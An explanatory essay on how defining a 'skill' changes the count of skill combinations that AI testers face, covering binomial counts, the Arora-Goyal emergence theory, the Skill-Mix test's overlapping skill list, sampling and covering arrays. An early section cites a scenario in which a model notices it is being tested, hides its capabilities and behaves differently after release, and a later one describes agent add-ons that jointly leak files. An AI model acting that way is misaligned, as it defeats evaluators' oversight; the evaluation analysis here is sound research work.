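# How the Definition of a Skill Sets the Number of Combinations AI Testers Face

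## What a count of skill combinations depends on

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models before release to find out what the models can do and how they tend to behave. They use a limited set of exam questions and simulated jobs, and specialists spend a few weeks trying to provoke bad behaviour. A common argument holds that such testing can't be complete, because a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents) has thousands of skills, real tasks draw on several at once, and the possible combinations run into the billions, far more than anyone could test. Nobody can count the skills or the combinations without first deciding what counts as one skill.

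### The argument as its holders put it

*Evaluations*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) last updated in January 2025, presents the argument as one about danger. Its example combines deception with situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Each looks manageable when measured alone, but a model with both might notice the test, hide what it can do, and behave differently after release. A model could therefore pass most safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and still have dangerous combinations of capabilities that nobody had tested.

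CeSIA's *Limitations*, the closing part of the chapter, gives the example of a model good at planning that works with a second model that has access to information, inside a system with permission to use outside tools. It compares this to harmless chemicals that combine into a dangerous compound. CeSIA refers to "millions of potential interaction patterns", calls comprehensive testing "fundamentally intractable", and asks how anyone could be confident after exploring 0.001% of the interaction space.

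The 0.001% figure appears in a rhetorical question with no list of interaction patterns to support it, so a reader cannot check it. The unit also changes between Grey and Segerie's introduction, which is about the capabilities of one model, and the passage on interactions, which is about systems that combine models, tools and permissions. Even "one model" needs a definition. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature presupposes an answer to when two language models are the same one, yet lacks a framework for counting them.

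None of this refutes the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as one limit of current evaluations that testing before deployment cannot anticipate all future failure modes, and that claim does not depend on a count of combinations. The count is supposed to show how much of what matters testers miss, whether a tenth of it or all but a hundred-thousandth.

### From a list of skills to billions

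A skill list is a set of items that someone has written down and treats as separate skills, and N is the number of items on it. A k-way combination is a set of k different skills from the list that a single task uses together. Exhaustive testing means testing every combination up to some chosen k. The number of k-way combinations is the binomial coefficient C(N,k), read "N choose k". MathWorld's *Binomial Coefficient* defines it as the number of k-member subsets of a set of distinct items. For example, four items form six pairs.

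The formula comes from counting picks. There are N ways to pick the first skill, N − 1 ways to pick the next, and so on for k picks. This product counts every set once for each order in which its members could have come up, and k items have k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 orders. Dividing removes the repeats:

C(N,k) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) / k!

| Length of list | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
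|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 |
| N = 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | about 7.5 × 10^7 |
| N = 1,000 | 499,500 | about 1.7 × 10^8 | about 4.1 × 10^10 | about 8.3 × 10^12 |

The counts in the billions are in the bottom row. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses N = 1,000 to illustrate the growth, though its own test of whether chatbots can combine language skills started from a list of 101. In their 2023 theory of how such skills emerge, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal refer to thousands of skills. With 100 skills, the count passes a billion only at k = 6.

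At a fixed k, the count grows as a power of N. Doubling a long list multiplies the number of five-way combinations by about 2^5, or 32, which is not exponential growth. Growth is exponential when k has no upper limit, because each added skill then doubles the number of possible subsets. A list of 100 skills has about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets of all sizes. CeSIA's claim that scenarios grow "exponentially" is correct only in this case. Anyone who quotes a total therefore has to state k as well as N, and the choice of k is a claim about how many of the listed skills one task uses.

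### What counts as one item

The formula assumes that the items are distinct and that someone has already decided what they are. The German logician Gottlob Frege, in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), showed why every count requires this decision. He observes that you can find the weight of a stone without being told anything more, but if you are handed a pile of playing cards and asked for its number, you need to know whether to count cards, complete packs, or honour cards in the game of skat. A pile consisting of one standard pack is both one pack and 52 cards. Frege also gives the examples of the *Iliad*, which is one poem or 24 books, and a pair of boots, which is one pair or two boots.

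Menzel (1988) points out in *Frege Numbers and the Relativity Argument* that one can divide a pile of cards into the top and bottom halves of each card, divide those into left and right halves, and, by mixing such divisions, count virtually any finite number of parts. By contrast, two people may describe the same set in different words, but if they disagree about its members, at least one of them is wrong. A skill list is a set, so it has a definite length. A model's overall ability is more like the pile, because the number of skills counted in it depends on how one divides it.

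Frege also says that a concept has a finite number only if it marks off its items in a definite way and does not allow them to be divided arbitrarily into parts that fall under the same concept. "Syllables in the word 'three'" meets this condition because no part of that one syllable is another syllable of the word. "Red" does not, because a red thing can be cut into pieces that are also red. The word "skill" has the same problem if it isn't defined further. Writing a legal brief is a skill, but so are parts of that work, such as structuring an argument or choosing the order of two sentences. Without a rule for where to stop dividing, the question "how many skills does the model have?" has no answer.

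Once a list has a rule for what goes on it, its length is a fact, not a matter of opinion. Frege illustrates this with the North Sea. We choose where to draw its borders on the map, but our choice doesn't determine what is true of the water inside them. Similarly, a botanist who counts a flower's petals reports a fact. One count can still be better than another, because people can argue about whether the rule behind it suits the purpose.

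*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed for comparing language models on particular applications, defines a capability as a named behaviour that appears in at least one reference application, is measured by at least one declared attribute, and can differ between models. The first three applications yield ten capabilities. The paper describes this list as a bookkeeping device and makes no claim about how capabilities are organised inside a model. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 252 combinations of five, few enough to test one by one. But the list is short because the testbed is small, so its length is not evidence of how much a model can do.

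### Splitting, merging and ordering

A list of skills can be fine-grained, with many narrow skills, or coarse-grained, with a few broad ones, and a single taxonomy can offer both. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cognitive capabilities of language models into 14 domains, such as memory, reasoning and creativity, and divides the domains into 91 subskills. There are 2,002 ways to choose five of the 14 domains and 46,504,458 ways to choose five of the 91 subskills, about 23,000 times as many.

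A single decision about how to divide skills can also change the total. Fang and colleagues split language into two domains, one for literal meaning and one for meaning in context. If they had kept it as one, they would have had 13 domains and 1,287 five-way combinations, 715 fewer. In general, adding one item to a list of N adds C(N, k − 1) k-way combinations, because the new item can be combined with any k − 1 of the existing ones.

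One way to split a skill is into kinds, which are alternatives, so a task may use any one of them. For example, a tester might replace translation with translation from French, from Korean and from Swahili. If every skill on the list has m kinds, each old k-way combination becomes m^k new ones, because each of its k skills now comes in m versions. With m = 3 and k = 5, each old combination becomes 243 new ones. Applying the formula to the longer list gives a slightly larger increase, because it also counts sets that contain more than one kind of the same skill. Going from 1,000 skills to 3,000 multiplies the number of five-way combinations by about 245.

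Whether those extra combinations deserve attention depends on the model. If it translates French well and Swahili badly, the tester has a reason to split skills by language. If it handled all three languages alike in every setting, the split would multiply the number of named combinations by 243 without adding any new behaviours.

Splitting a skill into parts replaces it with components that are all used whenever the skill is. Long division, for example, consists of estimating a digit, multiplying and subtracting. Splitting raises k as well as N, so the formula gives a far larger count. A list of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs. If each skill is split into three inseparable parts of its own, the list grows to 300 items, a task that used two skills now uses six items, and C(300,6) is about 9.6 × 10^11. The split creates no new tasks, because only 4,950 of those six-item sets consist of two complete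 triples. The rest, which outnumber them by almost 200 million to one, don't describe anything a model could be asked to do.

Breaking skills into parts can also reduce the number of combinations to test, if the skills share parts. Subtraction, for example, is used in both long division and giving change. Ten parts form 120 different triples, enough to give each of 100 skills its own. Any combination of those skills, whatever its size, then uses some subset of the same ten parts, which have only 1,023 non-empty subsets. If the outcome depended only on which parts were used, the 75 million five-way combinations would fall into at most 1,023 classes. That is a strong condition, because the way a task arranges its parts usually matters too. Still, breaking skills down further can raise or lower the count, depending on whether each part belongs to one skill or to many.

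Merging interchangeable skills lowers the count. Suppose 100 skills fall into 20 groups of five, and swapping one skill for another in the same group never changes a test's result. Testers then need to distinguish five-skill combinations only by how many skills come from each group. There are C(24,5), or 42,504, ways to spread five picks over 20 groups with repeats allowed, compared with about 75 million combinations on the unmerged list.

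Interchangeable skills may still add something to each other when a task uses two of them, but overlapping skills do not, because they share a definition or because exercising one already exercises the other. If the skills in each group overlap so completely that using two is the same as using one, a combination is defined only by which groups it draws on, and the count drops again, to 21,699. Partial overlap is common in actual lists. Fang and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive, and they describe moral reasoning as building on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend) when a judgement depends on someone's intentions. A task that calls for such a judgement tests both skills, even if it was written to test only moral reasoning.

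Counting order, by contrast, raises the total. C(N,k) counts sets, so "search, then summarise" and "summarise, then search" are one combination. Counting sequences multiplies the total by k!, which is 120 at k = 5 and turns 75 million into about nine billion. Order hardly seems worth counting when a sentence has to contain a metaphor and a syllogism, but it can be decisive for an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. An agent that reads a private file and then sends a message to an outside server can leak the file, but it can't if it sends the message first.

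### Combinations named, combinations that differ, tests needed

The textbook's figure of 0.001% depends heavily on these choices, even when the tests and the model stay the same. A tester who ran 753 different five-way tests on the list of 100 skills would cover 0.001% of the combinations. If the skills fell into the 20 interchangeable groups described above, and each test used a different mix of groups, the same tests would cover 1.8% of the mixes. If combinations were instead counted as ordered sequences of the 100 skills, the tests would cover less than 0.00001% of them.

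Different arguments depend on different counts. The number of combinations that can be named from a list can be calculated from N, k and whether order matters. How many of those combinations the model handles differently depends on the model. The number of tests a developer needs depends on the model and on what the developer wants to know, since estimating an average takes far fewer tests than ruling out a single disaster.

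Counting skills by what they can do, rather than by name, can greatly reduce the number of combinations. In a June 2026 security study, *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues examined 651 add-on packages for AI agents, which their makers call skills. Each package had passed inspection. The researchers checked all 211,575 pairs for dangerous combinations, such as one package that reads files installed beside another that sends data out. Their scanner recorded which of eight capabilities each package had and judged each pair by its combined capabilities. Eight capabilities have 256 subsets, so the scanner could distinguish at most 256 cases among the 211,575 pairs.

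That description may have been too coarse. A human auditor reviewed a sample of the scanner's hits and upheld an estimated 18% of them. The auditor could reject a hit because, for example, the scanner had misread a package or the context made the pair harmless. A list of eight capabilities leaves out that context. The number of pairs that really differ therefore has no fixed relation to the scanner's 256. It may well be larger, but the figure of 211,575 is not evidence that it is.

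A combination is compositionally redundant when its result can be predicted from results on its members or on other combinations, so testing it adds little. For example, if a model translates correctly 95% of the time and summarises correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, it should translate and then summarise correctly about 86% of the time. A tester would learn almost nothing from measuring 85%, but measuring 40% would reveal something that neither separate test had shown. Testers can find this redundancy only through measurement, whereas they can often find overlap by reading the definitions on the list.

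The formula behind the argument against testing also gives a general reason to expect a good deal of redundancy. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a sequel to *SKILL-MIX*, starts from the point that N base skills have C(N,k) combinations of interest, so a model must generalise to combinations it has not seen. If billions of combinations are too many to test, they are also too many to have learned one at a time. Any competence a model has across them must come from something more compact than a table of combinations, and a tester may be able to use the same regularity to predict results. This reasoning is weaker than it may look, because generalisation can fail in unexpected places, which is just what people who argue against testing fear.

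Naming can also inflate a count when a list includes composite skills, which are combinations treated as single skills. Adding all 4,950 pairs to a list of 100 skills gives 5,050 entries, which form about 12.7 million pairs. Those pairs produce only about 4.1 million different sets of the original skills, because each set of four appears three times and each set of three appears six times.

Even where every combination does behave differently, one test can cover several combinations. A task that uses ten skills contains 45 pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs of 100 skills takes at least 110 such tasks. Software testers design test sets on this principle. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep learning systems on disturbed inputs, describes the standard tool, the covering array, which is a small set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every group of t factors. Three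 on/off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests (all off, and the three with exactly two switches on) show every pair of switches in all four of its states. The approach assumes that most failures come from interactions among a few factors. These four tests would miss a failure that needs all three switches on.

Sampling cuts the number of tests further if the tester wants an average. Yu and colleagues found that a few hundred runs were enough to estimate how well a model handles random combinations. The size of the pool hardly affects the precision of the estimate. With 300 independent draws and a true pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is just under six percentage points, whether the pool holds 75 million combinations or eight trillion. Sampling is less useful for ruling out rare failures. If all 300 draws succeed, the failure rate could still be up to about 1% at 95% confidence,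 and 1% of 75 million is about 750,000 combinations. The argument against exhaustive testing is strong here because rare and serious failures are possible, and a shorter list would not remove that possibility.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session of use will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. The tester draws tasks at random from the system's expected use, records the failures, and computes an upper bound on that probability after each task. Testing can stop when the bound drops below a chosen threshold, say 1%. The method keeps the risk of stopping too early below a level set in advance, no matter how often the tester checks the bound. The calculation does not count combinations, so it uses neither N nor k. However, the guarantee is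 about frequency in expected use, so a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a million sessions could fall well below the threshold.

Counting failures instead of skills still requires a rule about what counts as one thing, because the tester must decide whether a new failure is of a kind already seen. Li and colleagues build on a classic estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, that divides the number of kinds observed exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions produce 12 kinds of failure that each occur once, the estimated chance of meeting a new kind next time is 1.2%. If the tester merges those 12 into three broader kinds of four failures each, the estimate drops to zero, even though the system hasn't changed. Li and colleagues leave the rule to the developer, who may use a fixed list of categories or a measure of similarity. They also mention the option of counting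 a failure as new if the fixes made for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. This gives the rule a practical basis that lists of skills usually lack, since merging four failures into one kind is then justified when one repair handles all four.

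## The theory that speaks of thousands of skills without listing them

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal tried to explain why larger language models gain many abilities at about the same time, including the ability to combine skills. Sanjeev Arora is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Anirudh Goyal is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Their theory refers to thousands of skills without listing them, and it does not depend on having such a list.

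### How the theory links skills to texts

The theory starts with two sets of points, one for skills, such as dividing two numbers or working out what a pronoun refers to, and one for pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text if a reader needs that skill to understand the text. In one example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about permits and demonstrations.

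Arora and Goyal assume that each text is produced by drawing k skills at random and composing a passage that needs all of them. The draws are independent, but some skills may come up more often than others. Multiple-choice questions inserted into the text test whether a model has understood it. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts linked to that skill. Its competence on a k'-tuple, a set of k' skills, is its success rate on questions about texts linked to all k' of them.

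A wrong answer counts against every skill the text uses. If a text uses five skills, one mistake lowers the score on five single skills and ten pairs, even if only one skill caused it. Arora and Goyal accept this harsh rule because it lets them avoid defining what a skill is or what combining skills means.

A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its prediction error has two parts. One part is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The other, the excess, reflects what the model has not learned. Arora and Goyal rely on scaling laws that other researchers had fitted to training runs. According to these laws, making both the model and its training data ten times larger cuts the excess roughly in half. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on the inserted questions fall in step with the excess.

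Fewer errors on texts need not mean broad competence, because the remaining errors might all hit the same skills. The main theorem limits how far this can go. Let θ be the share of texts the model fails, and let α be the share of skills that the theorem makes no promise about. Each of the other skills has at most a share βθ of its texts among the failures, for any β above 1 that satisfies

H(θ) + kθ × [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

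where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). The proof counts the ways in which failed texts could pile up on a group of skills and shows that a random graph almost certainly contains none of them. For example, if each text uses eight skills and the model fails 10% of texts, then at least 80% of skills have no more than about 31% of their texts among the failures.

The theorem allows some skills to fail completely. If 1.3% of skills failed every time and each text drew eight skills, about 10% of texts would fail, as in the example.

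### Where the thousands come from

Arora and Goyal write that scholars "have discovered and named thousands of skills" and that well-trained models have undoubtedly discovered many more. They cite neither a list of the named skills nor a measurement of how many more the models have discovered. Elsewhere they suppose that there are tens of thousands of elementary skills, and in a worked example they set N at 10,000 "just for illustration".

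N is therefore an assumption of the theory. The theorem's condition holds for any number of skills, as long as there are far fewer skills than texts. Testing the theorem's predictions on real models could not determine N, because the prediction is the same for a thousand skills as for a million.

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) explained the theory to a general audience using an example of 1,000 skills. It gave the number of ways to combine four of them as 1,000^4, or a trillion. That figure counts each ordering separately and allows repeats, so it is about 24 times the number of sets of four different skills, which is about 41 billion.

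### Treating a combination as one skill

To get a result about combinations, Arora and Goyal apply the same theorem to a different set of items. Their Lemma 12 does this for pairs of skills. They join the test texts two at a time, at random, into longer texts, keeping all the questions and adding none. If each original text has k skills, each joined text has 2k, which can be viewed as k random pairs. They treat each pair as one composite skill. In the new graph of joined texts and pairs, each text again links to k random items, so the theorem applies unchanged.

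A joined text counts as failed if the model makes a mistake in either half, so the failure rate at most doubles. A tenfold scale-up halves the failure rate on single texts, which cancels the doubling. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. Arora (2023) summarized this in a short talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, by saying that k, the number of skills combined, doubles with ten times the scale. This is the minimum the theory gives, and real models could improve faster.

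The theory therefore doesn't distinguish a single skill from a combination of skills. A list of 1,000 skills and a list of the 499,500 pairs they form can both serve as the set of skills, and the theorem gives the same guarantee for each.

The proof also replaces each skill with identical copies in proportion to its frequency, to handle skills that occur at different frequencies. If half the skills on a list of 100 occur ten times as often as the other half, the proof works with 550 items, which form 150,975 pairs instead of 4,950. By definition, the model is equally competent on all copies of a skill, so the extra pairs add no new behaviour.

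No question about a joined text requires a skill from the first half to work together with one from the second, so a model could answer every such question correctly and still fail a task in which the two skills interact. The proof derives its guarantee for pairs from error rates on separate texts, so it assumes compositional redundancy and provides no evidence that real combinations are redundant. It also doesn't support the argument against testing, because it derives success on most combinations from the model's overall error rate. As with sampling, though, even a small share of exceptions could be a large number of combinations.

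### How few skills the novelty argument needs

Arora and Goyal can answer the objection that N is a guess. They want to show that language models do more than repeat what they have seen, contrary to the view that they are "stochastic parrots". To show this, they only need a model to handle more combinations of skills than its training text could have contained, and that argument works even if N is quite small.

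In their study of the Skill-Mix test, Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a large public training corpus, contains at most 5 × 10^10 sentences. If each sentence shows one combination of k skills, the possible combinations outnumber the sentences once the total number of skills, N, reaches about 1,050 at k = 4, 362 at k = 5 or 185 at k = 6. These thresholds grow much more slowly than the corpus. With a thousand times as much text, the threshold at k = 6 would still be below 600.

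The argument does not work for small k. Pairs of skills would outnumber the sentences only if there were more than 316,000 skills. Even at k = 4, Quanta Magazine's example falls just short, because 1,000 skills form 41 billion sets of four and the corpus may have 50 billion sentences. The figure of a trillion wrongly suggests a twentyfold margin. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, told the magazine that a model able to combine four of those thousand skills must be generalising, and he may be right, but this count doesn't prove it.

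The thresholds also rise under stricter assumptions. Arora and Goyal argue that a model competent on even 10% of k'-tuples must have mastered some that never appeared in its training data. That follows only if there are more than ten times as many possible tuples as tuples in the training data. A single sentence that uses ten skills also contains 210 sets of four skills. The table gives the approximate N needed in each case.

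| Assumption about the training text and the model | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination per sentence | 1,050 | 362 | 185 |
| One per sentence, and the model handles only 10% of combinations | 1,860 | 572 | 270 |
| Ten skills per sentence, all combinations counted | 3,990 | 1,090 | 446 |
| Thirty skills per page of 20 sentences, all combinations counted | 6,370 | 2,120 | 1,010 |

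The last row is closest to the theory's own pieces of text. Three thousand skills would be enough in every row at k = 5 and k = 6, but only in the first two rows at k = 4. These figures are cautious because they are calculated as if the corpus never repeated a combination. The novelty argument therefore holds up well for combinations of five or more skills, even if "thousands" is only a rough guess.

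### When skills do not combine at random

The assumption of random draws is harder to defend, though Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means". Yu and colleagues also assume independence when estimating how many combinations in their test are new. They checked this assumption only for pairs because larger sets required too much computation.

Clustering can greatly reduce the number of combinations that writers use. Suppose 10,000 skills fall into 100 fields of 100 skills each, and ordinary texts combine only skills from the same field. Writers then use about 392 million of the 4.2 × 10^14 possible four-way combinations. Fifty billion sentences could include each of those more than 100 times, so a model could handle everything people normally write without encountering a new combination. It might still fail on combinations that cross fields. Arora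 and Goyal acknowledge that their theory guarantees competence only on texts like those in the training data. Success across fields would be good evidence of novelty, but that evidence would come from testing the model.

In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) assume that skills depend on one another and that a few combinations are common while most are rare. They labelled instructions with the skills each one needs and grouped skills that often occur together. When creating training examples, they favoured combinations that span groups, because they thought combinations within a single group tend to be redundant. Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 36.3 on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, after training on 4,000 of these examples, compared with 30.8 after training on 4,000 built from random combinations. The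 result suggests that some combinations teach a model more than others, but it doesn't establish whether a tester can safely skip the less informative ones.

Nayak and Varshney (2024) changed the theory itself in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. They arrange skills in levels, with basic skills as prerequisites for advanced ones. Two skills on the same level form a direct link only if they appear together often enough in the training text and the language model has the prerequisites for both. They also assume that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. As few as 999 links can then connect 1,000 skills, although the skills form 499,500 pairs. A tester who could rely on this assumption would need to check far fewer pairs, but Nayak and Varshney assert it without deriving it.

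Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, extend the framework to models that reason before answering, and represent that reasoning as a random search through the skill graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related model in which only compatible pieces of knowledge link, and an ability appears once enough of them form a connected whole.

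In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask how many combinations a learner must see. Their tasks have T steps with D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T tasks. They prove that D × ln(100DT) training tasks, drawn uniformly at random, are enough for a learner to work out any new task from a few examples with at least 98% probability. With 100 operations and five steps, there are ten billion tasks, and about 1,080 of them are enough. So few are needed because the learner only has to see every operation at every step, not every sequence. The proof assumes that the learner gets unlimited examples of each training task and sees the result of each step. If the training tasks are chosen badly instead of at random, a model may train on nearly all the tasks and still fail on the rest.

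Arora's own group has gone on to define a combination by how its skills are arranged as well as which skills it contains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing given numbers. They treat each use of an operation as a basic skill and represent a solution as a tree that shows which results feed into which operations. For example, A/(B − C/D) and (B − C/D)/A both use two divisions and one subtraction, but they have different trees.

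The shape of the tree affected the models' accuracy. The researchers looked at four-number solutions whose final operation was division. The smallest model was correct 88% of the time when its answer had two numbers on each side of that division, 77% when it had three on the left, and 61% when it had three on the right. The largest model showed a narrower gap, from 91% down to 80%. A tester who recorded only which operations a puzzle required would miss these differences. The four operations form 14 sets of one to three members, but four numbers allow five tree shapes, each with 64 ways to fill in the operations, for a total of 320 arrangements, though some are algebraically equivalent.

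Some recent work, such as *Skill Neologisms* (2026), still uses Arora and Goyal's sets of skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) instead describes a task as a graph in which each point is one use of a skill and each arrow carries a result to the next use. Applying the same skill ten times in a row counts as a composition, even though the task's skill set has only one member. Under this description, C(N,k) does not give the number of possible tasks even when everyone agrees on the list of skills, because tasks can keep getting longer without using a new skill.

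## The 101 skills of the Skill-Mix test and how far they overlap

The Skill-Mix test lists 101 language skills, whereas Arora and Goyal's theory has no such list. Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, built the test in 2023 to find out whether chatbots can combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training data. The 101 skills form 79,208,745 combinations of five. A later paper printed the list with definitions, so anyone can check how many of the skills are separate.

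### How the test works

For each task, a program draws k skills and one of 100 topics at random, and a model has to write a short text on that topic that shows all k skills. In one example the topic is sewing and the skills are metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, writes an answer, and can then improve it. The final text may have at most k − 1 sentences, so the skills can't each have a separate sentence. Yu and colleagues averaged more than seven minutes per question when they took the test themselves with four skills.

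A second model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, grades the text out of k + 3 points. Each skill earns one point, and the other three are for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. In the sewing example, the answer compared needles to keys for making melodies and then digressed to birdsong. It earned the points for metaphor and red herring but not the one for modus ponens. The pass rate used below is the share of tasks with full marks, counting the best of each model's three attempts at a task.

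The skills in Skill-Mix include altruism and self-serving bias, which a model has to illustrate in a text rather than exhibit itself. People disagree about when a text illustrates a concept. When five language researchers graded the same five answers, their grades differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's grades. Model graders can differ more. On tasks with five skills, GPT-4 gave its own answers full marks 36% of the time, while Meta's LLaMA-2, grading a smaller sample, gave GPT-4's answers full marks 63% of the time.

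### How Yu and colleagues chose the skills

The 101 skills in Skill-Mix come from a longer list, drawn from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, theory of mind and related subjects, plus literary devices from Wikipedia. Every skill had to appear in Wikipedia, so that any language model would have been trained on text about it, and had to have a definition that an average college student could follow.

Yu and colleagues then removed skills that appear in almost any text, because a model could score on them by accident. One was pied piping, in which a question word brings other words with it to the front of the sentence, as "which" brings "house" in "Which house did she buy?" They also removed skills that even a human would struggle to grade, skills too specialised to fit the topics, and skills that are hard to combine with others, such as situational irony (for example, a fire station burning down).

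The list is therefore a selection of skills that combine well. Its length isn't an estimate of how many language skills exist, and pass rates on it probably overstate how well models combine language skills in general. Someone looking for combinations that go wrong would want to keep some of the skills this filter removed.

Despite the filter against common features, the list still contains many of them, including subordinate clauses, phrasal verbs (such as "run out of") and unaccusative verbs, whose subjects do not bring about the action, as in "The tree fell." People use these features of grammar all day without trying. Yu and colleagues later measured how often the skills occur in RedPajama, the public training corpus, and found 17 that appear in at least 5% of passages. They recommend leaving those out, which would reduce the list to 84 skills and cut the number of five-skill combinations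 by 61%, to 30,872,016.

To stop developers from training models for the test, Yu and colleagues released only ten skills and ten topics with their code and kept the rest for a leaderboard. They recognized that random prompts, if leaked, would soon reveal the full list. About a hundred five-skill prompts would be enough, on average, to show all 101 skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, which used the test to study training on skill combinations, later printed the full list in its appendix.

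### Where the entries overlap

The paper's printed list of 101 skills has 104 entries. The paper divides the skills into 53 for training and 48 held out for testing, but the two tables have 59 and 45 rows. The three extra entries hardly matter to anyone running the test, but they raise the number of possible combinations of five skills by almost 13 million, to 91,962,520.

Some entries are kinds of others. The list includes "fallacy" as well as nine entries whose names or definitions call them fallacies. The example for "fallacy" is the argument that God does not exist because no one has proved that God does, which has the form of a tenth entry, *argumentum ad ignorantiam* (the argument from ignorance). The list defines straw man as "a type of diversion", and it has separate entries for diversion and red herring, whose definitions are nearly the same. It defines a categorical syllogism as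 an argument that "infers a conclusion from two premises". That definition is broader than the one logicians use, and it makes modus ponens and four other entries categorical syllogisms. A logical proposition is any statement that is true or false, so almost every declarative sentence contains one.

In other cases, using one skill requires using another. The accident fallacy applies a rule of thumb to an exception, and the list defines it as an error within a statistical syllogism. Statistical syllogism, an argument from what is mostly true to a particular case, is also on the list. Both are among the ten released skills, and 56 of the 252 possible five-skill combinations of those ten (22%) include both. One task asked for both in a text about gardening. A human answer began with Tom deciding to water his cacti every day because water is good for most plants, and this reasoning alone satisfies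 both definitions.

Three of the skills are types of ellipsis, which means leaving out words the reader can supply. Answer ellipsis omits words from a reply, sluicing from a question ("Phoebe ate something, but she doesn't know what") and pseudogapping from a verb phrase. These skills don't overlap in the strict sense, because using one doesn't mean using the others.

The paper keeps whole categories together when separating training skills from test skills, because skills in one category "can be highly related".

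### A merging rule and the new count

One way to count the overlap is to fold an entry into a broader one if its printed name, definition or example makes every use of it a use of the broader one too, and to drop an entry if almost any sentence satisfies it. This rule removes 26 of the 104 entries. It drops logical proposition and folds the other 25 as follows.

| Entry kept | Entries folded into it |
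|---|---|
| Fallacy | Appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, ad populum, post hoc, accident, composition, division, false dichotomy, equivocation, ad ignorantiam |
| Categorical syllogism | Modus ponens, modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism, hypothetical syllogism, statistical syllogism |
| Diversion | Straw man, red herring |
| Spatial orientation | Spatial reasoning |
| Sympathy | Empathy |
| Gestural communication | Decoding nonverbal cues |
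| Reasoning about motivations | Identifying a speaker's intention |
| Reasoning about effects | Reasoning about indirect effects |
| Default reasoning | Commonsense law of inertia |
| Presupposition | Complex question |
| Metaphor | Synecdoche |

Some of these overlaps are debatable. Synecdoche, which names a part to mean the whole, counts as a metaphor only because the list defines metaphor as referring to one thing by mentioning another. A literary scholar would distinguish the two. Empathy and sympathy have different definitions, but the example for each is someone telling another person that they are sorry.

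The rule leaves 78 skills and 21,111,090 combinations of five, 73% fewer than the official 79,208,745. The same overlaps also support the opposite rule, which keeps the specific skills and drops any broad skill that one of them is an example of. That removes 13 skills and leaves 91. Oddly, it deletes metaphor, a stock example of the test's skills, because synecdoche counts as a kind of metaphor.

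A tester could also merge more freely. They could treat the three kinds of ellipsis as one skill, group the enthymeme, which is a syllogism with an unstated part, with the other syllogisms, and expand "fallacy" to include seven more entries that logic textbooks usually treat as fallacies, such as ad hominem and slippery slope. That leaves 68 skills. The coarsest grouping uses the paper's own eight categories, such as literary, logic and common sense.

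| Version of the list | N | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries as printed | 104 | 91,962,520 |
| Official number | 101 | 79,208,745 |
| Specific entries kept | 91 | 46,504,458 |
| Without the 17 common skills | 84 | 30,872,016 |
| Broad entries kept | 78 | 21,111,090 |
| Broad entries kept, families merged | 68 | 10,424,128 |
| Categories only | 8 | 56 |

Tasks that require the same thing twice account for less than half of this reduction. Among the 104 entries, 27 pairs overlap in the strict sense. A random set of five has at most about a 5% chance of including such a pair, and another 5% chance of including logical proposition. Removing only the sets with a redundant member would therefore leave at least 82 million of the 92 million.

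The merging rule goes further because it treats different kinds of fallacy as interchangeable, though a model might succeed at an appeal to popularity and fail at an appeal to emotion. The definitions alone justify removing only about a tenth of the combinations, and test results would be needed to justify removing three quarters.

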